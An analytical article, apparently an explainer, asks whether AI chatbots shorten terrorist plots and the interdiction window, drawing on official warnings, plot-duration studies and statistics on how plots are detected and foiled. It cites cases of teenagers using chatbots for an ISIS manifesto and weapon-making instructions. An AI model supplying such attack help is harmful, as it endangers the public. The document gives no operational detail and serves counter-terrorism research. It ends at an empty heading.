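# Does AI assistance shorten terrorist plots and leave less time to stop them?

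## Plots, interdiction and the two effects AI could have

Terrorist attacks usually take preparation. Attackers choose a target, obtain what they need and sometimes look for help, which gives police and intelligence services a chance to find and stop them. Artificial intelligence (AI), mainly in the form of chatbots, now helps people with research and planning, and some people preparing attacks have used it too. Officials in several countries warn that this help will shorten preparation and leave the authorities less time to intervene. Others worry more that AI will let people attempt attacks they would never have known how to carry out. Both effects could be real, or neither, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

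### The claim

K. Shanmugam, Singapore's Minister for Home Affairs and Coordinating Minister for National Security, gave the plainest official version of the worry about time in a speech on 18 August 2026 at *The Singapore Police Force Scholarship and MHA Scholarships Award Ceremony 2026*. He said that AI "compresses the time" between intending a crime and committing it. "Days of planning now takes minutes," he said, and so the police have less time to detect a crime, let alone prevent it. He also made a separate claim, that AI "lowers the barriers to entry", because what once took years to learn now takes minutes with the right prompt.

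Shanmugam was speaking about crime in general. He spent the most time on scams and online falsehoods, and gave two examples involving terrorism. Singapore detained one 17-year-old in 2024 who had used a chatbot to generate a pledge of allegiance to the Islamic State (ISIS) and an attack manifesto, and another in 2025 who had asked a chatbot for instructions on making weapons. Shanmugam did not say how much time either boy saved, or whether the second got an answer he could use. In *The Next Radical Shooter May Have An AI Assistant*, former CIA officer Sarah Adams repeated Shanmugam's warning and added that, according to Singapore's authorities, the boy detained in 2024 had made significant preparations for a stabbing attack and was only weeks away from carrying it out. That is hard to reconcile with planning in minutes, though nobody knows how long he would have taken on his own. The manifesto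 is also an odd test of the claim, since a stabbing does not require one.

Similar warnings differ widely on how much time AI could save attackers. In April 2026, at the *Opening ceremony of the Milipol Tech X Summit 2026*, a security-technology event, Shanmugam said that some new AI models can find unknown software flaws by themselves, and that this could cut the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it "from months to hours". In October, CBN News's *Former DHS Intelligence Chief Warns AI Could Shrink Attack Planning* (2026) reported a warning from a former intelligence chief at the US Department of Homeland Security that planning could shrink from years to hours. These figures can hardly all measure the same thing. The figure for cyberattacks is the easiest to believe, because nearly all the work of breaking into a computer is done on computers. Someone who wants to attack people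 in a street has to get there and obtain whatever he plans to use, and a chatbot can't speed up deliveries.

*MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (Adler, 2026) quotes an October speech by Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. McCallum warned of terrorists who want AI "to improve reconnaissance and attack methodologies". His warning is about quality and doesn't mention time, and better reconnaissance might take either more or less of it.

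### Plots and the chance to stop them

A plot is a plan by one or more people to carry out a particular act of violence. It begins when they decide to act and ends when they attack, are arrested or abandon the plan. Someone who admires a terrorist group and talks vaguely about violence does not yet have a plot. A preparatory act is a step towards a planned attack, such as a meeting, a purchase or a visit to the target.

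Plot duration is the time from the start of a plot to its end, but the start is hard to identify because only the planner knows when they decided to act. Researchers working from court files have to use an event that left a trace, such as the first purchase or the first recorded conversation, and studies differ in which event they choose. Shanmugam measured from intent, which is the earliest starting point and the hardest to put a date on.

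Interdiction means stopping a plot before the attack, usually by arrest. The interdiction window is the time from when somebody could first have noticed the plot until the attack. It can be much shorter than the plot, because a person may decide on an attack and think about it for months without any outward sign.

A recent Canadian case illustrates the window. On 21 August 2026 police arrested a Montreal teenager whom they suspected of planning a school attack. By Adams's account, the investigation had begun weeks earlier with intelligence from the FBI, and the authorities allege that he had posted threatening messages on Telegram, a messaging service. If so, the window was open by the time he posted them. Nobody can say when it would have closed, because no attack took place, and the same is true of any plot that police stop. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research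 institute in The Hague, notes in *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* that the police allege the teenager used AI in the "potential planning" of the attack. When Adams wrote, prosecutors had not charged him, and the police had not said which system he used or what he asked it.

Plots end in one of three ways. In a foiled plot, other people stop the planners. In a failed plot, the attack goes wrong without outside intervention, for example because a device does not work or the planner loses his nerve at the last moment. In a completed plot, the planners carry out the attack. Official counts tend to cover only foiled plots. MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 "late-stage attack plots" since the start of 2020, according to Counter Terror Business' *MI5 director general gives annual threat update*, a trade-press report of McCallum's speech in October 2025. That figure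 excludes plots that the authorities broke up early and plots that failed.

An attack that police would have foiled may succeed if its planner moves faster, and one that would have failed through ignorance may succeed if its planner knows more. Some datasets merge foiled and failed plots into a single category of attacks that did not happen, so they can't be used to tell these two effects apart.

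### Saving time and supplying knowledge

AI has a speed effect if it lets people who could already carry out an attack prepare it faster. It has a skill effect if it lets people attempt or complete an attack they lacked the knowledge for.

Suppose Paul, a lone actor who prepares and acts without accomplices, decides to attack a public gathering. Without AI, he picks a simple method that he already understands. He spends four weeks at home reading and organising, then five weeks making purchases and visiting the place. In a second version, a chatbot does much of the reading and organising, which shortens that stage to one week, but the purchases and visits still take five. In a third version, Paul plans a larger attack that he would otherwise have given up or botched for lack of knowledge. The chatbot supplies that knowledge, so he goes ahead, but the larger attack requires more purchases,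 more visits and some practice.

| Version | At home | Outward steps | Plot duration | Interdiction window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, simple attack | 4 weeks | 5 weeks | 9 weeks | 5 weeks |
| AI saves time, same attack | 1 week | 5 weeks | 6 weeks | 5 weeks |
| AI supplies knowledge, larger attack | 3 weeks | 12 weeks | 15 weeks | 12 weeks |

The numbers are made up, but they illustrate a point that the official warnings omit. A shorter plot leaves the police less time only to the extent that someone might have noticed it during the weeks that were saved. The table assumes that nobody could have noticed Paul while he sat at home, so when AI saves him three weeks, his plot becomes a third shorter but the police lose no time. If his reading had included a forum that investigators watched, the window would have covered all nine weeks, and the saving would have cut it to six.

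In the last row, the skill effect makes the plot longer and gives the police more than twice as long to find it. But without AI, the larger attack would not have been tried or would have gone wrong, and if the police miss it, the result may be far worse than the simple attack. New knowledge also doesn't always lengthen a plot. If Paul had meant to carry out the simple attack all along but misunderstood some part of it, a chatbot that corrected his mistake would turn a failed plot into a completed one without changing its duration.

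A July 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives reasons why newly capable people might or might not become more ambitious. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* counts it among AI's greatest benefits to terrorists that less-trained people can do what only experts could do before. It also points out that extensive experimentation exposes a group to surveillance and infiltration, which is the mechanism in the last row of the table. But terrorists are mostly conservative about methods. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks in the last decade, which CSIS explains by their dependability. Many people who could use AI to attempt something elaborate may still choose a simple attack because of the risk of failure. Any help from AI would then save them time or prevent mistakes.

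Shanmugam's remark about years of study being cut to minutes belongs with the skill effect, even though it is expressed as time saved. Very few would-be attackers will study for years first. If a person would otherwise have given up, AI has saved him no study time and has instead given him a capability he would never have had.

Uplift is the difference AI makes to what a person achieves, compared with the same person using other available sources. A chatbot's correct answer provides no uplift if a search engine would have served as well. CSIS observes that much of the information relevant to planning is already online, and that AI mainly helps by organising it and fitting it to the user faster. That would be uplift mostly in speed. But CSIS also expects AI to make inexperienced people more capable, since a chatbot can suggest ideas and advise on problems as they come up. Tacit knowledge limits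 this gain, because people acquire such know-how by practice or from a teacher, and written instructions do not fully convey it. CSIS notes that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, which AI cannot remove, and it expects a modest rise in the competence of lower-level attackers. Other sceptics doubt that chatbots have added much yet.

### More attempts, and a different trail

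AI could also lead to more successful attacks without making any one plot faster or better. If preparing an attack looks easier, more people may try. Some will be incompetent, and police will catch others, but investigators' time is limited, so more plots mean less attention for each. An official who saw only the rising number of attacks might wrongly conclude that plots were getting faster or cleverer.

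AI could also change the trail of evidence that a plot leaves. Adams argues that every additional person a planner has to approach, and every additional step he has to take, gives someone another chance to notice. A friend who is asked a strange question may tell a relative or call the police, and a planner who asks a chatbot instead avoids that risk. But the chatbot conversation may itself be evidence. Adams suggests that it could be the one place where questions about weapons, targets and timing appear together, when a teacher or a parent would have noticed only one of them.

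Both of these change the detection rate, the chance per unit of time that somebody discovers an ongoing plot. The rate falls if a chatbot replaces a helper who might have talked, and rises if using the chatbot leaves a record that someone reads before the attack. The size of the fall depends on how many helpers planners had to begin with, and a man who already works alone has fewer confidants for a chatbot to replace. McCallum said in 2025 that MI5's teams were mostly investigating individuals and small groups, as Counter Terror Business reported.

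### What would count as evidence

To show a speed effect, a researcher would need to find that planners with AI finish sooner than planners of similar experience preparing similar attacks without it. A fall in the average length of plots would not be enough, because the shift towards lone actors, who have no meetings to arrange, could also cause it. A rise in completed attacks by people whom the police had begun to investigate but did not reach in time would be more persuasive. Experiments can also help if they find that AI makes people quicker at tasks they can already do unaided.

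Evidence for the skill effect would have to show that AI helps people do things they could not have managed alone. In case records, that would mean untrained attackers completing kinds of attack that used to require training, or a falling share of plots that fail because of the planner's own mistakes. In experiments, it would mean novices with AI succeeding at tasks where novices with a search engine fail. A chatbot's answer to a dangerous question is not evidence of this effect unless the answer changes what someone manages to do.

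If more people are trying, plots with every kind of outcome should become more common, and clumsy failures should increase at least as fast as completed attacks. Counts of foiled plots are a poor guide on their own because they also rise when police receive more tips or make arrests earlier.

Whether the trail left by an AI conversation helped stop a plot depends on when the authorities found it. A chat that prompted the investigation counts as a gain for detection, but one that officers found afterwards on a seized phone helps only the prosecution. The loss of helpers is harder to observe, since a friend whom nobody consulted has nothing to report. Evidence of it might appear in interviews, if planners describe asking a chatbot what they would once have asked a comrade, or in a falling share of foiled plots that were discovered through a tip from someone who knew the planner.

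## How long terrorist plots take

To judge whether AI shortens plots, we need to know how long they took before planners had chatbots. Kaplan (2012) found no published estimate. His paper, *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, estimates an average of 270 days, or about nine months. This figure is easy to misread because most of the plots it is based on ended when police made arrests.

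### Kaplan's estimate

Kaplan, who teaches management sciences at Yale, started with federal terrorism prosecutions between 11 September 2001 and 30 June 2011. Most of the defendants had no link to a specific plot against the United States, and many were charged with giving money, training or other support to terrorist groups. Kaplan found 26 jihadi plots to attack Americans in these records and nine more in an earlier list. Of the 35 plots, seven ended in an attack or an attempt and 28 in arrests.

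Court papers rarely reveal when a plot began, so for each plot Kaplan looked for an early start date, before which it probably did not exist, and a late start date, by which it clearly did. In one case, a prisoner in California told an associate in December 2004 to recruit and arm a team, so Kaplan set the early start at 1 December. He set the late start at 19 May 2005, when another member began looking up the Israeli consulate in Los Angeles online. He dated the plot's end to 31 August 2005, so it lasted between 104 and 273 days. Kaplan found both start dates for 30 of the 35 plots.

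He then treated every day between the two dates as equally likely to be the true start. Let S(x) be the share of all plots that last longer than x days. The chance that a plot's duration falls in the Californian range of 104 to 273 days is S(104) − S(273). Kaplan calculated the matching probability for each of the 30 plots and searched for the curve S that made the whole set most likely. Plots with vague start dates still count, but they affect the shape of the curve less than plots with well-dated starts.

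Kaplan also had to correct for truncation, because a plot could enter the data only if it ended within the study period. A plot that began in January 2011 would be included if it ended within six months but not if it took a year, so the data include only the short plots among those that started late. Kaplan corrected for this by dividing each plot's probability by the chance that a plot with the same range of start dates would have ended within the period.

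The estimated average was 270 days, with a standard error of about 40 days, and 95 per cent of plots lasted between 33 and 750 days. A second calculation, which assumed no particular shape for the curve, gave an average of 268 days. Very long plots raise the average, so the median on Kaplan's fitted curve is lower, at about 226 days.

Kaplan measured each plot until the arrest or the attack, whichever came first, and left out plots that fizzled out. The 270-day average therefore includes plots cut short by arrest, which might have needed much longer to complete. In *Pathways to Terror*, Freeman, Tucker and Merten (2010) tried to estimate how much longer two plots would have taken if police had not broken them up in 2007. One was against the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey and the other against JFK airport in New York. They compared the plots with other attacks and judged that both were two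 to four months from completion. By Kaplan's dates, the Fort Dix plot had already run for between 269 and 489 days, so it might have taken 11 to 20 months in all. This assumes that the plotters would have kept to the usual pattern, an assumption that Freeman and colleagues admit may be a problem.

Five of the datable plots ended in an attack or a real attempt, including the Fort Hood shootings of 2009 and the Times Square car bomb of 2010. Those five lasted about 190 days on average, measured from the middle of each range of start dates. This average may understate how long a plot takes to reach an attack, because police may have stopped slower plotters who were on course to carry one out.

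### Other groups and other methods

Kaplan studied only jihadists. The American Terrorism Study, a database at the University of Arkansas, covers every ideology and goes back to 1980. In *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors*, Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues used it to date the preparations for about 270 attacks and planned attacks up to October 2016. The planning cycle, their term for the period of preparation, averaged 310 days, but the median was only 108 days and the longest cycle lasted more than six and a half years. The average is close to Kaplan's 270 days, but the two studies' medians are far apart.

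Planning time varied widely by ideology. Half of the attacks by environmental extremists took 20 days or less to plan, while 56 per cent of far-left attacks took 286 days or more. Much of this difference is probably due to the method of attack. Smith and colleagues graded incidents by the sophistication of the weapon, and nearly half of the least sophisticated took 20 days or less. Only 6 per cent of the most sophisticated took 20 days or less, and 41 per cent took at least 286 days.

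Smith's *A Look at Terrorist Behavior*, an earlier article from the same project, reported an average of 92 days for international terrorists and 14 for environmental ones. The 92-day average is based on ten incidents, and Smith warned that a few extreme cases, such as a 1990s plot against New York landmarks that took years, can distort these averages. A group that repeats a familiar method has much less to prepare each time, and the environmental cases included 21 attacks by one group, The Family, which did 85 per cent of its known preparation within six days of the planned attack.

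Freeman and colleagues found the same thing among larger attacks. They broke preparation into nine phases and dated as many of them as they could for 23 cases, including the September 11 attacks, the Madrid train bombings and, for comparison, two school shootings. The phases fell into three stages:

| Stage | Phases | Usual time before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Building a group | Networking, training, general planning | A year or more |
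| Setting up the operation | Recruitment, financing | Six months to a year |
| Final preparation | Detailed planning, weapons, logistics, last preparations | A few months |

Eight of the 23 attacks were a group's second or later, and these took less time because the group already had its people and skills. The final stage still began several months before the attack, and sometimes ten to twelve. Freeman and colleagues did not choose their cases at random, and they saw no reason why the stages must always come in the same order. But if the pattern holds more widely, experience mostly shortens the early stages of a plot and has little effect on how long the final preparations take.

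### Lone actors

In the American Terrorism Study, lone attackers tended to plan faster than groups of four or more, perhaps because they had nobody to recruit or wait for. The planning cycle lasted 95 days or less in 56 per cent of attacks by one person, compared with 36 per cent of those by the groups. But almost a quarter of the lone attackers took 286 days or longer.

Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, found even longer preparations among 55 lone actors in Europe and North America, most of them from before 2011. Only 11 per cent decided to attack impulsively. For the rest, most kinds of planning and preparation began months or even years before the attack or the arrest. Lone actors tended to choose a target late, often after they had begun gathering the means to attack, so many seem to have wanted to do something violent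 long before they knew what they would do.

Schuurman and colleagues call their timings suggestive, and two of their choices probably made the plots look longer than they were. They chose most of their cases because a lot of information was available about the preparations, which favours people who prepared a lot. When a source gave only a range of dates for an activity, they used the earliest likely date.

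Active shooters, who try to kill people in a populated place and often have no political aim, can be much faster. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined 63 of them for the FBI. According to its key findings, as reprinted by the security news site OODA Loop, 77 per cent spent a week or longer planning, but only 46 per cent spent a week or longer obtaining the means to attack. Most had acquired their guns legally. For people like these, there may be very little preparation for AI to shorten.

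### Were plots already getting shorter?

All of these data end by 2016, six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they can't show any effect of chatbots. They do contain signs that plots were already getting shorter.

Plots inspired by ISIS, which began in the United States in 2013, were generally shorter than earlier plots by supporters of al-Qaeda and its allies. In the American Terrorism Study, 19 per cent of the ISIS plots took more than 95 days, compared with 76 per cent of the al-Qaeda plots. All the ISIS plots took less than 286 days. Of the ISIS plots, 62 per cent involved six or more recorded preparatory acts, slightly more than the 56 per cent for al-Qaeda, but ISIS supporters chose simpler attacks. Smith and colleagues put 40 per cent of the ISIS incidents in their most sophisticated category, compared with 71 per cent of the al-Qaeda incidents.

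The comparison uses only roughly 30 ISIS plots and 40 al-Qaeda ones. It also omits any slow ISIS plot still under way in October 2016, the same kind of truncation that Kaplan corrected for.

The dates Kaplan published hint that plots became shorter over time, though he did not look for a trend. If each plot began midway between its early and late start dates, the median duration was about 330 days for the first 15 plots to end, between December 2001 and June 2007, and about 180 days for the last 15, which ended between August 2007 and May 2011. Police may have been stepping in sooner by then. The plotters were also changing. Al-Qaeda had sent some of the early ones, such as the shoe bomber Richard Reid, while many of the later ones acted on their own initiative.

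A continued move towards simple attacks could make plots since 2022 shorter than those of the 2000s, even without AI. There are also so few plots that a handful of unusual cases could create or hide a trend. For example, the FBI's study of lone offender terrorism reviewed 52 attacks over more than four decades, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

### Why the figures differ

The studies were not measuring quite the same thing, and the differences are large enough to explain most of the disagreement.

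| Study | Cases | Start of the clock | End of the clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 30 jihadi plots, US, 2001–2011 | Between an early and a late start date | Arrest or attack | Average 270 days |
| Smith and colleagues | About 270 incidents, all ideologies, US, 1980–2016 | First dated preparatory act | Actual or planned date of the attack | Average 310 days, median 108 |
| Freeman and colleagues | 23 large and small attacks, several countries | Networking, training or general planning | Attack | Often more than a year |
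| Schuurman and colleagues | 55 lone actors, Europe and North America | First sign of each activity | Arrest, or actual or planned attack | Months to years |
| Silver and colleagues | 63 active shooters, US, 2000–2013 | Planning or obtaining the means | Attack | 77 per cent planned for a week or more |

The choice of starting point can nearly double the measured length of a plot. For the Fort Dix plot, Kaplan's early starting point was a firearms practice in January 2006, which gives 489 days, and his late one was a visit to the base that August, which gives 269. Freeman and colleagues would start even earlier, when the members of a group met and trained together, which may be before they had any attack in mind.

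The measured length of a plot also depends on the end point a study uses. Smith and colleagues counted up to the planned date of an attack even when police had prevented it, which should give longer durations than stopping at the arrest. Their median is still about half of Kaplan's. The most likely reason is that their data include many quick arsons by environmental extremists, while Kaplan's include none.

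Investigators can also lengthen a plot by letting it continue. A witness cooperating with the FBI rode along on the August 2006 visit to Fort Dix, and the arrests came nine months later. Smith and colleagues list what investigators weigh at such a point, including whether they have time to place an informant and whether to wait for more evidence. The recorded duration of such plots therefore depends partly on when the police choose to make arrests. An undercover officer who offers to supply a weapon may also shorten a plot by saving the planner months of searching, or may keep him from dropping a plan he would otherwise have abandoned.

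Finally, most of the cases come from prosecutions. The American Terrorism Study contains only cases that reached federal criminal courts, so it tends to miss people who gave up unnoticed and attackers who died before anyone could charge them. Prosecutors also date a plot from acts they can prove, which usually makes it look shorter than it was.

### What fills the time

Information can shorten a plot only if the lack of it is slowing the planner down. He may spend much of his time on tasks other than finding information.

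Part of the time a plot takes is spent deciding to attack. In the cases that Schuurman and colleagues studied, the intention to use violence usually formed well before the detailed planning, and in 44 per cent an identifiable event triggered the planning. Finding facts faster would not obviously speed up this decision, but it might do so by affecting motivation. Schuurman and colleagues argue that people stay motivated only if they believe they are capable of carrying out the attack. Someone who gets quick and confident answers might reach that belief sooner, whether or not it is justified.

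AI could most plausibly shorten the time planners spend learning. Smith and colleagues found that planners tended to acquire expertise early, often through online research, and more than half of the recorded instances came over three months before the attack. But acquiring expertise made up only 7 per cent of all preparatory acts, compared with 29 per cent for obtaining and storing materials and 8 per cent for surveillance of targets. These are percentages of acts, not of time, and a single recorded act of research may have taken an afternoon or half a year. Reading at home is also the kind of activity most likely to be missing from court files.

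Advice may save a planner from buying the wrong materials, but he still has to find the money, make the purchases and wait for deliveries. Some planners have nothing to buy. Many of the lone actors who used guns already owned them for hunting, sport or ordinary crime.

Some attackers also spend time practising, which reading cannot replace. About a third of the lone actors studied by Schuurman and colleagues practised shooting on their own, and a similar share took firearms training. The actual shares may be higher, because the researchers had no information on this for about 30 per cent of cases.

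Some plotters also spend time waiting for a particular date. A man in Kaplan's data planned to attack a Christmas tree lighting in Portland, Oregon, in November 2010. The date was fixed, so if he had finished his preparations in half the time, he would only have waited longer. It is hard to know how common such waiting is. Schuurman and colleagues looked for a quiet period between the end of preparation and the attack and found no sign of one in 47 per cent of cases. In the others, either they lacked the information or police had arrested the planner before he was ready.

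These activities also overlap, which further limits how much time AI could save. If a planner reads in the evenings while he saves money for a purchase, reading faster does not let him buy it sooner. Faster reading shortens the plot only when the next step has to wait for the reading. None of these studies recorded which steps delayed others, so nobody can calculate the time saved by subtracting the phases AI might do from the total.

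Kaplan's statistical analysis comes closest to dividing a plot's duration into phases. He reasoned that plotters first choose a target and a method, then arrange the logistics and carry out the plan. A two-phase curve fitted his data clearly better than a one-phase curve. When he allowed the phases to differ in length, the best fit had one averaging about 97 days and the other about 174. However, he could not rule out two equal phases averaging 135 days each, and he could not tell which phase was longer, because the total is the same in either order. He also did not observe any plotter moving from one phase to the next.

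Taken literally, the model implies that plots would still last between 97 and 174 days on average even if AI eliminated all the time spent choosing a target and a method. That would be a large saving, but the plots would still take far longer than the minutes and hours cited in official warnings. The estimate also assumes that AI would eliminate all the time people spend hesitating.

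## How plots are detected and how many are stopped

How much a faster plot would hinder the police depends on who tells them about it and how early. Researchers have studied several hundred cases to find out, although they disagree about what counts as a plot.

### Recent counts

EU member states reported 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, according to the *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Europol, the EU's police agency. Attackers completed 22 of them and failed in three, and the authorities foiled the other 20.

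The share of attacks foiled varied greatly by type of attacker. The authorities foiled 15 of the 24 jihadist attacks and four of the five right-wing ones. They foiled none of the 12 by left-wing extremists and anarchists, who completed 11 and failed in one. Between 2023 and 2025, member states reported 65 left-wing and anarchist attacks, of which the authorities foiled one. These attackers mostly target buildings and vehicles, so police may put less effort into finding them beforehand.

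All 15 foiled jihadist attacks were in France, Austria and Belgium. Germany reported four completed attacks and no foiled ones, although German police arrested a man in April 2025 on suspicion of preparing a serious act of violence. Member states classify cases under their own laws, so a country that reports no foiled attacks may be recording them in another category.

In *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US*, Zoschak and Keneally (2026) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, counted 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots. They count an incident as an attack once the perpetrator deploys or tries to deploy a weapon, even if nobody is injured, so the attack total includes failed attempts. They define a plot as a planned attack that did not go ahead, provided that the planner had taken some visible step such as obtaining a weapon. They include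 school shooters with no political aim but leave out attacks on property, which Europol includes.

Zoschak and Keneally also left out an estimated 100 to 500 threats against schools because they knew too little about them. Some of these may have been real plots, and if as few as 35 were, the number of disrupted plots would double. The total of 74 was 27 per cent higher than in 2024, but some of that rise may not be real because Zoschak and Keneally had improved their method of finding cases.

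British authorities stopped 19 late-stage plots between the start of 2020 and October 2025, according to the official count, or between three and four a year. That count comes without a matching count of completed attacks, so we cannot use it to calculate what share of plots the authorities stop.

### The share of plots that the authorities stop

Older American studies report a higher share of foiled plots than recent counts do. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examined 86 plots against US targets between 1999 and 2009, of which the authorities foiled 68 (79 per cent). *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson, 2017) was produced for START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. It covers 121 jihadist plots between 1993 and 2017, of which 82 per cent were foiled at least in part. The share looks lower in Western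 Europe. Nesser (2024), in *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)*, calculated that counting only launched attacks would miss 58.2 per cent of jihadist attack activity there.

| Source | Cases | Share foiled |
|---|---|---|
| Europol | 45 attacks of all kinds, EU, 2025 | 44 per cent |
| Europol | 24 jihadist attacks, EU, 2025 | 63 per cent |
| Zoschak and Keneally | 74 attacks and plots against people, US, 2025 | 47 per cent (includes any plots the planners dropped) |
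| Strom and colleagues | 86 plots to kill or to destroy critical infrastructure, US targets, 1999–2009 | 79 per cent |
| START | 121 jihadist plots, US, 1993–2017 | 82 per cent, wholly or partly |
| Nesser | Jihadist plots and attacks, Western Europe | 58 per cent |

Much of the variation in the share of plots foiled comes from the choice of cases. Strom and colleagues excluded more than 135 attacks on property by animal-rights and environmental groups, none of which the authorities had foiled. Including them would have lowered the foiled share from 79 per cent to about 31 per cent.

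These percentages also can't be read as the chance that police will stop any particular plot. Some of the foiled plots would have come to nothing anyway. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, describes the Lackawanna Six, men from near Buffalo, New York, who had trained at an al-Qaeda camp in 2001. The US government presented their arrest in 2002 as a major success, but they were not actively planning an attack at the time. Other plots are missing from the counts because police stopped them so early. The chronology of European jihadism described in the University of Oslo's *Foiled plots* includes a foiled plot only if there is good evidence of intent, of material steps such as getting a weapon, and of either a specific target or a clear official statement that an attack was coming. It would leave out a case in which police arrested a man who had only talked about an attack.

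Dahl listed 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets, at home and abroad, from 1987 to October 2010. Police, intelligence services or other outsiders foiled 128 of them. In 15 cases the attackers tried and failed, in nine they called the attack off, and in 24 Dahl could not establish the reason. Even if AI had corrected every mistake in those 15 attempts, fewer than one in ten of the 176 plots would have succeeded as a result. The skill effect could still be large, because Dahl could not list people who gave up for lack of knowledge before anyone noticed them.

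### Who finds out, and how

Most foiled plots in the American studies came to light because one person said something to another. Among the 68 that Strom and colleagues examined, the first clue came from the public in 20 cases, from federal police in 20, from state or local police in 15 and from intelligence work in 13. They also sorted the clues by type. In 12 cases a member of the public reported a specific plot, and in another 12 the planner unwittingly asked an informant or undercover officer to join in or help. Police discovered 12 more plots while investigating other crimes, from robberies to traffic offences. Internet monitoring produced the first clue in only three cases.

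Dahl found much the same in 89 plots that the authorities foiled inside the United States. Informants, undercover officers or tips from the public helped foil 66 of them, and intercepted communications, including online monitoring, helped foil 11. In eight cases a police or customs officer came across the planner by chance.

START's figures at first seem to contradict this, because surveillance leads the list.

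| Route (per cent of foiled plots) | Strom and colleagues: first clue | Dahl: any contribution | START: main means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip from the public or family | 18 | 74, including informants | 17 |
| Informant or undercover officer | 18 | Included above | 29 |
| Police work on other matters | 18 | 9 by chance, 7 by other police work | 4 |
| Online monitoring or interception | 4 | 12 | Not separate |
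| Surveillance of all kinds | Not separate | Not separate | 36 |

The difference arises because the studies recorded different moments in the same investigations. In the Fort Dix plot, for example, the plotters took a videotape to an electronics shop in January 2006 to have it copied to DVD. An employee saw men on the tape firing what he took to be automatic rifles, and he told the police the next day. The FBI then placed an informant in the group, later added a second, and watched the men for 15 months. The plot therefore counts as a tip in a study of how plots first came to light, but as an informant or surveillance case in a study of how they were foiled.

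Tips from the public matter even more in a wider set of cases that includes attackers without a political aim. Irving's article for the research organisation RAND covers 640 plots between 1995 and 2020 that endangered, or would have endangered, at least four people in a public place. More than half ended before anyone got hurt, two-thirds of them because of a tip from the public. In one case, a woman called for help about her grandson's written plans for an attack. Irving adds that people worried about someone more often talk to that person themselves or do nothing than make a report.

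The figures for online monitoring are probably too low for today. Strom and colleagues stopped collecting cases in 2009 and Dahl in 2010. Both relied on public sources, and intelligence agencies rarely explain how they intercept messages. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercounted plots detected this way. According to Europol, two young men in Belgium who wanted to attack a prominent public figure came to the authorities' attention in September 2025 through their internet searches about explosives. The latest of the American studies stops in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so none of them could include a clue from a ChatGPT conversation.

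Strom and colleagues found no case in which stockpiles of weapons or materials provided the first clue to a plot, and only one in which possible reconnaissance of a target did. Stockpiles mattered later, when police searched a suspect's home and found the evidence they needed for a full investigation. A planner who keeps quiet may therefore run less risk while buying materials than the number of purchases suggests.

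### How far the planners have got

START's 2017 data also show when the authorities learned of a plot. Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson divided plots into stages that begin with communicating the intention, continue with acquiring the means, practising, and choosing a target and method, and end with the attack. They had enough information to do this for 114 plots.

| Stage at which the plot came to light | Plots |
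|---|---|
| Communicating the intention | 61 |
| Acquiring the means | 13 |
| Practice and training | 1 |
| Target and method settled | 6 |
| Carrying out the attack | 30 |
| Afterwards | 3 |

The authorities discovered most of the 114 plots either very early or only once the attack was under way. They discovered only 20 in between, during the preparations that AI might shorten. If those preparations had been faster, the authorities would have had less time to discover the 20 plots and might have missed some. Faster preparation would have made no difference to the 30 plots that the police discovered only during the attack.

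For the 61 early discoveries, speed matters if it lets a planner strike before anyone acts on the information. When a planner tells an acquaintance what he intends, the police can be slow to act if he still needs three months to prepare, but not if he needs a week. In half of the foiled plots in *Building on Clues*, the first clue was not enough to open a full investigation, and the police needed time to search, watch or question people before they had sufficient evidence.

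In many of the cases in START's 2017 brief, the police seem to have had time to spare. They let 26 of the 61 plots continue until the planners had a complete plan or tried to carry it out, probably to gather evidence for a trial. In most of the 12 plots that reached the final stage, undercover officers had supplied weapons that did not work, so the police largely controlled the pace. If AI helped people plan faster, the police might have to make arrests sooner, with weaker evidence. Some prosecutions could then fail, and those failures would not appear in any count of attacks.

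Lack of time usually wasn't the problem, either, when the authorities had a clue but the attack went ahead. Strom and colleagues found missed clues in seven of the 18 executed plots they studied. In four cases, officials either didn't follow up the clue or didn't pass it on. Almost a year before the 1999 Columbine High School shootings, police had grounds to search the home of one of the attackers, who had been bragging online about building bombs, but they never did. In the other three cases, the attacker was already under investigation or court supervision. Two of those attacks were shootings that seem fairly impulsive. They come closest to what officials fear from AI, an attacker who moves faster than an investigation, but neither shooter seems to have needed elaborate planning.

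### Lone actors

Because so many plots are discovered when someone talks about them, plotters who talk to nobody should be the hardest to catch. Strom and colleagues found that nearly 30 per cent of plots by individuals reached the point of attack, compared with 16 per cent of those by groups.

START's data on jihadist plots suggest that a plot's success depends more on whether the attacker had contact with others than on the number of attackers. Two-thirds of the plots involved only one attacker, but just 14 per cent involved a "true" lone wolf, somebody who had no direct guidance from outside and never met anyone he took for a fellow believer. Many of the other single attackers therefore had some contact with others, in some cases with an informant. Of the lone wolves and possible lone wolves, 63.2 per cent had at least some success, compared with about a fifth of all plots in the dataset.

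Some of this advantage may come from the method of attack. START found more bombings among the foiled plots and more armed assaults among the successful ones, and a person with a gun or a knife has less to prepare. Europol reports that lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks in the EU in 2025, nine of them with blades. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026), a review of 41 official reports from 23 EU countries, found that security services worry about individuals and small cells who mobilise quickly, use whatever is to hand and have had little previous contact with the authorities. These attackers are already fast, and a chatbot can't save much time for someone who uses a kitchen knife.

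### Do faster plots succeed more often?

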